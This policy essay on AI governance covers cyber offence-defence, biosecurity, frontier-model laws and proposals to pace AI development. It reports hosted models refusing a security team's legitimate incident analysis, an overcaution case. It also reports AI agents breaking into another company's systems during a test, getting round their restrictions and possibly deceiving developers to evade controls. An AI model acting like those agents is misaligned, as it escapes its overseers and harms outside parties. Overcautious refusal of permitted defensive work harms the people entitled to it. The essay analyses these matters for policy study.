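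When computer worms first spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a time, and 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded with better operating systems and browsers, automated testing and bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments and companies to extend bounties beyond technology products and to pay for AI-assisted tests of hospitals, schools and power grids.

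The comparison with fuzzers is weak because a fuzzer only finds a crash, and a skilled person then has to work out how to exploit it. AI can now do much of that work. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and it built working attacks for 8 of them without help. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, without access to the source code. For this kind of task, a shortage of experts no longer slows attackers down much.

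These experiments also show how a repair can help an attacker. A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can see where the flaw was. Everyone who has not installed the update is then at greater risk. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Developers had published these fixes in Firefox's code but had not yet sent them to users. Mozilla can respond by sending fixes to users sooner. A hospital has a harder problem because it may have to test an update on medical equipment before installing it.

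This matters because a restriction that provides a head start of four to seven months could protect one industry almost completely but leave many computers in another exposed. If, for example, half of the remaining vulnerable computers in one industry install the update each month, about 6 per cent are still vulnerable after four months and less than 1 per cent after seven. If hospitals update only a tenth of their remaining vulnerable computers each month, 66 per cent are still vulnerable after four months and 48 per cent after seven.

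The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who similarly says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. This is a good reason to give defenders early access. It is also a reason to spend that time helping the slowest organisations as well as finding more flaws.

Mozilla's figures do not settle the offence-defence balance, even for well-run software. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* claims that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". That depends on how many flaws are left and whether attackers will find the same ones as defenders. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and a model finds 60 per cent of them for the defender, who repairs them all. If an attacker's copy of the model finds the same 600, none of them are useful to the attacker. If its searches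 are independent of the defender's, it finds about 240 flaws that the defender missed, and the attacker may need only one of them.

Defenders who control their own code have clear advantages in finding and repairing flaws, but it is still an assumption that those advantages outweigh AI's help to attackers across the economy. AISI's tests cannot settle the question either, because they used simulated networks with no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. They measured how well a model attacks a weak network, which may resemble the networks of many schools but not that of a large bank.

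### The safeguards that blocked a victim

Companies also practise nonproliferation when they train hosted models to refuse dangerous requests. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that this cannot be the main defence, because a model often lacks the information to determine what a request is for. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may want to sell a product or steal passwords, and the model cannot reliably refuse the criminals without also refusing honest users. They would focus on defences such as email filters and browser warnings, which work regardless of who or what wrote the message.

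Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its security team wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders, which meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that safeguards on the commercial models it first tried blocked these requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused much of the work.

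The team switched to GLM-5.2, ran it on Hugging Face's own computers, and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days, without the attackers' data or the stolen passwords and keys leaving the company's systems. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded that there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models would perform. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open source is the fastest way to provide them.

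The episode is good evidence that refusals can hurt defenders when they most need help, but it does not show that open release makes the world safer overall. The attackers were OpenAI's own agents, running inside the company, so no rule about public access to models would have stopped them. The team also succeeded with GLM-5.2, a model several months behind the frontier. This suggests that a government could delay the release of the most dangerous models without depriving defenders of this kind of help.

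Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other organisations to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to test it before an emergency. AI companies could also verify security teams in advance and relax the safeguards for them. That would help large companies more than small ones, and a hospital would still have to send sensitive data to an outside company. A capable open-weight model therefore has an advantage for small companies and hospitals, even if publishing it also helps attackers.

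### Biology

Biological weapons are a harder case for supporters of resilience, because a single release of a contagious pathogen could spread around the world. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the risk is real, but they argue that information alone is not enough for an attack and that much of it is already online. An attacker also has to obtain materials, get access to equipment and learn practical skills that written instructions convey poorly. Governments can interfere with those steps whether or not the attacker uses AI.

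One such measure is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to a requested sequence. A company that screens orders compares the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. The protection depends on how widely and consistently orders are screened, since a buyer could go to a supplier that does not screen or divide an order among several. Kapoor and Narayanan also recommend tracking dangerous materials, using AI to assess new compounds and asking trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help.

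Most of these defences also restrict access. They keep DNA and dangerous materials from people who might misuse them, much as nuclear safeguards keep uranium from states. Kapoor and Narayanan favour these defences because they do not require strong controls on AI development.

A randomised trial gives some support to their claim about practical skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups, one with access to AI models and the internet and the other with access to the internet only. Both groups attempted harmless tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

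The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small harm and a large benefit. The trial tested novices in the summer of 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and even weaker evidence about what a trained biologist could do with them.

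In biology, both sides assume more about the offence-defence balance than they know. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that physical steps will remain difficult and that governments can control them. Supporters of restrictions assume that AI will help attackers more than screening and better vaccines help everyone else. A biological attack could do much more harm than most cyberattacks, and software companies' experience with patches is a poor guide to that risk. A developer could consistently publish a model that is good at finding software flaws but withhold one that can guide people through work with dangerous viruses.

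### Why governments have not prepared

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have underinvested in resilience. In May 2026 they wrote that they had not yet seen concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They blame a political system with too many opportunities to block decisions. Resilience requires a legislature to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of local organisations to act. A president can restrict an AI company much more easily, and many voters will like seeing the company bear the burden.

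Kapoor and Narayanan's policy faces a serious difficulty if a government rejects restrictions in favour of resilience but fails to build it, because the government then has neither. Someone who holds the AI safety view could reasonably prefer an imperfect restriction that officials can impose now to a better defence that they may never fund. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions become more dangerous when governments neglect resilience, because nothing limits the damage once a cheaper training method or a leak gets around the restrictions. Both arguments favour using any delay that restrictions provide to improve defences, but a government can do this only if it has set aside money and staff.

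Governments showed some signs of moving to strengthen defences in 2026. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, describes a White House order from the same month as the beginnings of a federal role, in which the government would help set priorities and share guidance. CSIS wants Congress to go further by requiring or strongly encouraging checks of government and civilian networks, and by paying for help where it is most needed, including at open-source software projects, small and medium-sized businesses and local utilities.

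These organisations need more than free access to a model. Someone has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, write the repair and install it without interrupting a water supply or a hospital ward. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer who writes as jyn says that Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, did a lot of useful work before open models caught up, but that both companies began selling them as products once the initial funding ended. Large firms can pay for these products, but a town's water company may need a public grant, and it needs the money before attackers have the model.

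## Regulating models or regulating their use

Besides paying for defences, governments can make someone legally responsible for preventing harm from AI. The duty can fall on organisations that use AI, such as a bank that lets a program decide who gets a loan, or on the companies that build the models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, whatever their customers do with them. Under the normal technology view, governments should mostly regulate use, through the regulators that already oversee each industry. Under the AI safety view, developers should have duties because some dangers exist before anyone has used the model for anything.

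### Who has the information

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor break down a phishing attack, in which a criminal tricks an employee into giving away a password. The attacker uses AI to scan social media profiles, picks out people who have posted personal details, writes each a convincing message and uses the passwords to get into their accounts. Much of this looks like ordinary marketing. The crime is visible only in the attacker's own software, which joins the steps together and which the model's developer never sees. A law that made the developer responsible for the email would therefore impose a duty that the developer lacks the information to meet.

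Narayanan and Kapoor think the same problem arises with lawful uses. A general-purpose model has more possible uses than its developer can foresee, so they oppose laws that make developers manage the risks of every setting where someone might deploy it. A medical regulator, for example, already knows what a missed diagnosis can do to a patient, and a hospital knows which staff will read the model's output.

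"AI as Normal Technology" also criticises crude rules on use. A law that labels the whole insurance industry "high-risk" would treat a program that reads scanned forms the same as one that rejects claims. A law that classifies decisions only as automated or non-automated gives companies no credit for better supervision, which discourages them from developing it. But clear rules can help a technology spread. After the Federal Aviation Administration set rules for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly.

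The case for duties on developers is strongest for abilities that a model has in every product built on it. If a model can guide someone through making a dangerous virus, a hospital that bought it to write discharge letters has no reason to test for that ability and lacks the expertise to do so. The developer can test for it before release, and also has the unreleased versions of the model and the records of what its AI agents did inside the company.

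Regulating AI industry by industry also leaves gaps. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test run by OpenAI itself. No bank or hospital was using the system, so rules written for banks and hospitals would not have applied. Use-based rules could cover such a test if testing counted as a use of AI, but the regulator would then need access to the developer before any product existed, which is most of what the AI safety view asks for.

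### What the laws require

Legislatures have tried both approaches, sometimes in the same law. The table compares three American laws on models with the two relevant parts of the European Union's AI Act. The American laws and part of the AI Act define the most advanced models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

| Law | Applies to | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
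| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power to train | Safety plan and means of shutdown before training; no release if the risk of mass harm is unreasonable; yearly outside audit | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish risk assessments; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
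| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models, with thresholds similar to SB 53's | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (since August 2025) | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documents for all; testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports for the most capable | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
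| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027) | Suppliers and users of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices | Risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and proof that the system meets the rules | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

SB 1047 was a clear example of the AI safety view. A 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as targeting models so advanced that none were yet known to exist. Developers would have needed a safety programme before they started training such a model. The bill would therefore have regulated a danger that had not yet appeared, before the model had any users to regulate.

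The bill's opponents included OpenAI, Meta and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Some worried especially about open-weight models, because a developer could face penalties for what strangers did with modified copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He gave a use-based reason in his veto message, saying that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. He also argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, an objection to the bill's threshold that would justify covering more models.

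Newsom then set up a working group on frontier models, whose report led to SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the new law. SB 53 still applies to developers, but it mostly requires them to disclose their practices. An earlier draft would also have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The final law only requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors.

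The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires more than transparency. A large developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes, so a company that promises not to release a model above some level of danger breaks the law if it releases one. The developer must also assess the risks of using its models internally and send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. This requirement reflects the AI safety view's argument that a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it.

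SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers stolen model weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and catastrophic harm only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in was one of the clearest failures of control so far, but it injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report it under SB 53 unless the agents had deceived the company in this way.

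Thresholds based on computing power have a similar weakness. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model with a dangerous skill, and two years later another company trains a model with the same skill using 3 × 10²⁵. SB 53 would not apply to the second model. The law partly allows for this problem by requiring a state department to recommend updated definitions every year. A threshold based on tested abilities would be more accurate, but a company would not know whether the law applied until it had built the model.

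New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amended act gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California (or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger). It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies.

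Narayanan and Kapoor have criticised SB 1047 but have long supported transparency from developers of high-stakes systems. SB 53 therefore gives both sides much of what they want, even though it regulates models. The two sides disagree more about whether developers should be legally required to get permission or stop work than about whether they should have legal duties at all.

### Europe's two sets of rules

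The EU AI Act regulates both models and uses. A company that trains a very capable model must test it and reduce its risks, and a company that sells a hiring program built on that model has separate duties. In principle, each duty falls to the company with the relevant information, but the seller depends on the developer for documents about the model, and the developer may not know how the seller will use it.

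The part that regulates uses has been harder to bring into force. Its first duties on high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027, with those for AI built into regulated products following on 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. By then, the duties on general-purpose models had applied for almost a year.

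Colorado had a similar experience. Its 2024 AI Act regulated systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. In May 2026, after lawsuits from xAI and the US Justice Department but before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law that mainly requires notifying people. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements.

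Both cases are a problem for the claim that governments can simply regulate AI where people use it. There are far more users than frontier developers, and each industry needs its own rules and standards. If AI spreads slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a 16-month delay may do little damage and may even give regulators useful evidence. The same delay would matter much more for agents that individuals can start using without waiting for an institution to buy them.

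### Making developers pay

Liability, the duty to compensate people one has harmed, lets a government regulate without deciding in advance which systems are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor use Marchant and Stevens's classification of four ways to govern new technologies. Risk analysis and precaution apply before any harm, while liability and resilience apply mainly afterwards. They agree with Marchant and Stevens that the first two suit AI poorly, because nobody can reliably identify the risks before deployment. They think liability works better but has limits, because it can be hard to prove what caused the harm and fear of lawsuits may discourage useful products.

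The Democratic representative Lori Trahan has drafted a federal bill, the CLAIM Act. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, it would let people sue a developer when its AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it. This would probably cover the Hugging Face break-in, since a person who did the same would have committed a crime. It fits the phishing example less well because writing a persuasive email is legal, so the victim would have a stronger claim against the criminal than against the developer.

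Liability also becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible harm grows. Suppose a company worth $10 billion takes a 1 per cent risk of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $100 million. It has a tenth of the incentive to be careful that it should have. Compulsory insurance could restore part of that incentive, and outside audits could help insurers set premiums. Neither would help with a catastrophe that left nobody to bring a claim, which is why people who fear such a catastrophe want duties that apply beforehand.

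### When government intervention is extraordinary

Kapoor and Narayanan offer a way to judge such duties in their reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They list three features of an extraordinary intervention: it is precautionary, it burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs.

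Governments have dealt with dangerous information before. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed requiring encryption products to include a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters responded by printing encryption code on T-shirts.

After the Oklahoma City bombing, Congress considered a bill to ban bomb-making instructions, then narrowed it to cover what a person knowingly did with them. That bill is the closer precedent for choosing between regulating models and regulating their use. An equivalent AI law would punish someone who gave a model to a known terrorist but let other developers publish their weights.

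Both precedents fit AI imperfectly. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, while a model that finds software flaws can help an attacker as much as a defender. Someone with bomb-making instructions still has to build the bomb, but an AI agent can carry out a cyberattack itself. A law that depends on what a developer knew would also not cover a developer that carelessly published a dangerous model.

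The table shows how the three marks apply to the main proposals. The last column gives Kapoor and Narayanan's own verdict where they have published one. The verdicts labelled "inferred" and all the entries under the three marks come from applying their definitions.

| Measure | Precautionary? | Burdens people not responsible for the harm? | Bypasses normal lawmaking? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
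| Transparency duties | Slightly | Slightly | Not if passed as a law | Supported (theirs) |
| Mandatory audits | Slightly | Slightly | Not if passed as a law | Supported (theirs) |
| Voluntary testing before release | Slightly | Slightly | Partly, if set up by executive order | Low on the scale (theirs) |
| Compulsory testing, with a power to block release | Yes | Yes, if the fear is misuse by others | Not if passed as a law | Fairly high (inferred) |
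| Liability for developers | No | Only if they must pay for other people's crimes | Not if passed as a law | Low (inferred) |
| Licence to train a model | Yes | Yes, if the fear is misuse by others | Not if passed as a law | Extraordinary (theirs) |
| Ban on open-weight models | Yes | Yes | Not if passed as a law | Extraordinary (theirs) |

The results depend on how the government acts and which danger it is trying to prevent. When the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to block two Anthropic models, it acted without new legislation and restricted a company because of what others might do with its products. A law requiring Anthropic to contain its own agents would be new legislation, and it would restrict the company because of what its own systems might do.

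The marks measure how much justification an intervention needs, not how much good it would do. A ban on publishing one model that could design viruses gets the same three entries as a ban on all open-weight models, though the first would impose a far smaller burden and might prevent more harm. Kapoor and Narayanan allow some precaution, so the remaining disagreement is over how often all less restrictive measures would fail.

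### Large firms and small ones

Opponents of duties on developers also argue that such duties protect large companies from competition, because compliance has fixed costs. If reports, lawyers and tests cost $5 million a year, that is 1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but 0.01 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. SB 53 avoids most of this problem by exempting smaller companies from its most demanding duties, and the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier.

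An exemption also weakens safety protections, since a small company can build a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged that it might need another law for such cases. A licensing requirement would be more likely than a disclosure rule to entrench large firms, because a company that failed to get a licence could not compete. But rules on use can also favour large firms, since a small medical-software company may find it harder than a large rival with a legal department to prove that its product is safe.

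### Federal or state law

In the United States, the argument over what AI rules should require has become mixed up with an argument over who may write them. Under federal pre-emption, a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. The national law can set a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws.

Technology companies want a single standard. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that conflicting state definitions would be especially expensive for small firms. The association estimates that pre-empting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate relies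 on the association's own assumptions. If firms adopt AI slowly mainly because they have to reorganise their work, removing state laws would raise much less revenue. The association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but only 131 became law.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and denying some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. The Federal Trade Commission later proposed a policy statement under which laws such as Colorado's would be invalid if they conflicted with federal rules. EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission could override state law.

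The order does not fit Kapoor and Narayanan's definition of an extraordinary intervention well, because it restricts states rather than companies. But it did bypass Congress, so people who object to emergency orders against AI companies because of concerns about democratic accountability have reason to object to it too.

The dispute also divides Republicans. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill with duties much like SB 53's and a separate plan to protect children from harmful chatbots. The bill passed a House committee without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary.

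Fiefia would let states deal with children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. He objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His division closely follows the one between regulating uses and regulating models. State officials can see how a chatbot affects local children, but a virus or a cyberattack can cross state borders, and frontier developers serve the whole country.

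The leading federal bill originally made a similar division. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, after releasing a draft in June that contained the three-year freeze. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports among the bill's requirements, with heavier duties for larger developers. The bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in those areas, but states could still have regulated the companies and people that use AI.

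This would have given audits a firmer legal basis than SB 53 does, but the bill would also protect licensed auditors from most lawsuits. PolicyRisk (2026), a legislation tracker, describes one narrow exception, for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms might agree to audit a technology that could cause enormous damage. But an auditor that cannot be sued for carelessness has less reason to be thorough, so the government would have to check the auditors itself.

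On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would make the federal law a floor instead of a ceiling, so state laws that protected people more would survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that the new version would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. A floor would keep SB 53's stronger provisions in force, but someone would have to decide which law protects people more. For instance, a federal rule might set a shorter deadline than California's 15 days but define an incident more broadly or more narrowly.

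### The accord and the new Congress

While Congress was considering the bill, the White House relied on voluntary commitments. Shortly before the June draft, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

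The voluntary accord covers developers, one of the targets of regulation that AI safety advocates favor, but it lacks the legal force they call for. A company under competitive pressure could drop its promises without legal penalty. SB 53 may give those promises a little more weight, because it forbids developers from making seriously misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that falsely claimed to have carried out a safety audit could therefore break California law.

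Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. If every member votes, overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Trump said he would "become Mr. Veto" and then probably make deals, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026).

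The National Law Review expects investigations to come before legislation. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal safety standards and independent audits before release. Other Democrats have suggested licences or a federal charter like a bank's. The party agrees that developers should have duties but, like the researchers, is divided over whether developers should need permission.

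A bill on disclosure and audits, which both camps of researchers already support, has the best chance of attracting Republicans. A federal limit on how strict state laws can be has become much less likely, so the states will probably continue to set the strictest American rules. From 1 January 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of the serious AI incidents its officials have reviewed. The summary will be anonymous, and because SB 53 defines these incidents narrowly, it could leave out a break-in as serious as the one at Hugging Face.

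## How fast to train and deploy

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require AI companies to disclose their safety practices, but the companies still decide how fast to work. By late 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for limits on how quickly AI improves. "Slowing down AI" could mean slowing the training of more capable models, their release, or their adoption by the rest of the economy. A government could slow any one of these and largely leave the others alone, but people often argue as if they were a single choice.

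### Training, release and adoption

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January and starts selling it in June, and a hospital begins using it for discharge letters two years later. A law that stopped the company from training a more capable successor would still let the hospital adopt the existing model. Requiring hospitals to wait longer would protect patients from some mistakes, but the company could still train the successor.

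Someone can therefore want slower training and faster adoption. Many firms have yet to reorganise their work around AI, so they could do much more with existing models even if training slowed. In their joint 2025 article, both teams agreed that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, although the AI 2027 team fears what companies may train. A person worried mainly about discrimination in hiring might want no limit on training but slow adoption by employers.

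The three speeds affect one another. Customers' payments help fund the next round of training, so faster adoption can lead to faster training. If a company stops releasing models but keeps training them, the public knows less and less about the models it has. An AI company that uses its own models for research is also adopting AI, and the AI Futures Project worries about this adopter most. A government could slow AI companies' use of their own models for research and still encourage adoption in hospitals, schools and factories.

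### Releasing early or holding back

OpenAI argues in *How we think about safety and alignment* that developers cannot predict every problem from theory, such as the Bing chatbot's behaviour in long conversations, and have to learn from real use. Learning this way does less harm with a weak model than with a powerful one. Early release also gives customers the benefits sooner and defenders better tools. Mozilla, for example, used a new model to repair hundreds of flaws in Firefox.

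Frequent releases make each change smaller. The best models have been gaining about 14 points a year on Epoch's index of general capability. At that rate, if a company released a model every three months, each new model would score 3.5 points higher than the last, compared with 14 points higher if it released one a year. Schools, regulators and security teams would find the smaller steps easier to adjust to. If progress became twice as fast, the company would have to release twice as often to keep the steps the same size.

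People who want to hold models back point out that some harm is irreversible. A company can withdraw a hosted model, but it can't recall a virus that someone designed with the model's help. Both teams accept in their joint article that tests often miss misaligned behaviour, so passing them before release is only weak evidence that a model is safe. But delaying release doesn't prevent harm from a model used inside the company. A later release date would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face during a test.

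A developer can release AI gradually and still halt occasionally. In its statement of principles, OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further.

### Stopping at each stage

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to more people in steps and decides at each one whether to continue. The table gives examples of what could justify a halt.

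| Stage | Who can use the model | A reason to stop | What stopping achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The training team | Thieves could easily steal the weights, or the half-trained model appears to hide abilities | The more capable model does not yet exist |
| Internal use | The company's staff and AI agents | Agents get round their restrictions | The model stays out of research on its successor |
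| Limited release | Selected organisations, such as security firms | Users get past the safeguards | The company withdraws access from a few known users |
| General release | Any customer | The company cannot detect serious misuse | Further misuse through the company's service ends |
| Published weights | Anyone, permanently | The model has a dangerous ability that others could not defend against | The company must stop before publication, because it cannot recall the weights |

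Companies halted work at several of these stages in 2026. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that a security incident caused the delay. Parekh (2026) notes in the technology newsletter *AI* that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September.

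Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Parekh. The US government has also intervened in releases. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use for several weeks, and that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers because officials had found capabilities similar to those models in it.

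Halting one stage can make a problem at another worse. If Anthropic used new models internally for many months without releasing them, it would protect the public from misuse. But it would also miss what it could learn from customers, and outsiders would have less warning of what was coming. Outside evaluators could partly make up for this by studying the unreleased models.

### From a pause to pacing

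The Future of Life Institute's open letter came out in 2023. That year Paul Christiano, who had run a language-model alignment team at OpenAI, wrote that a global, long-lasting and enforced pause would reduce the risk significantly, but that governments were unlikely to agree to one without much clearer evidence of danger. In 2025 the institute organised another letter, calling for a moratorium on superintelligence. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that it had more than 50,000 signatures.

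In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued for a globally coordinated agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, frontier development (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei among the signatories.

The employees wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, they said society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorsed the request and took it as evidence that many employees expected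 automated AI research to accelerate soon.

The employees wanted government help because a company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two companies can each either race or wait. If both wait, each gets a benefit of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. Now suppose a law fined any company 3 for racing. Racing would then bring 1 against a rival that waits and −1 against one that races, while waiting would still bring 3 and 1, so both companies would wait.

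The companies could reach the same result by agreement, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

### Amodei's two essays

In that essay, published in September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was speeding up its own development, a claim METR's later study of Anthropic supported. The second was that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could cause a catastrophe. He thought such a swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He made this forecast as a company head who had seen unreleased models, and he offered no calculation that outsiders could check.

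He also said that he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any significant way, so researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. He thinks researchers can learn far more from current models, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. By pacing he means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so, not that companies halt training altogether.

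The September plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step.

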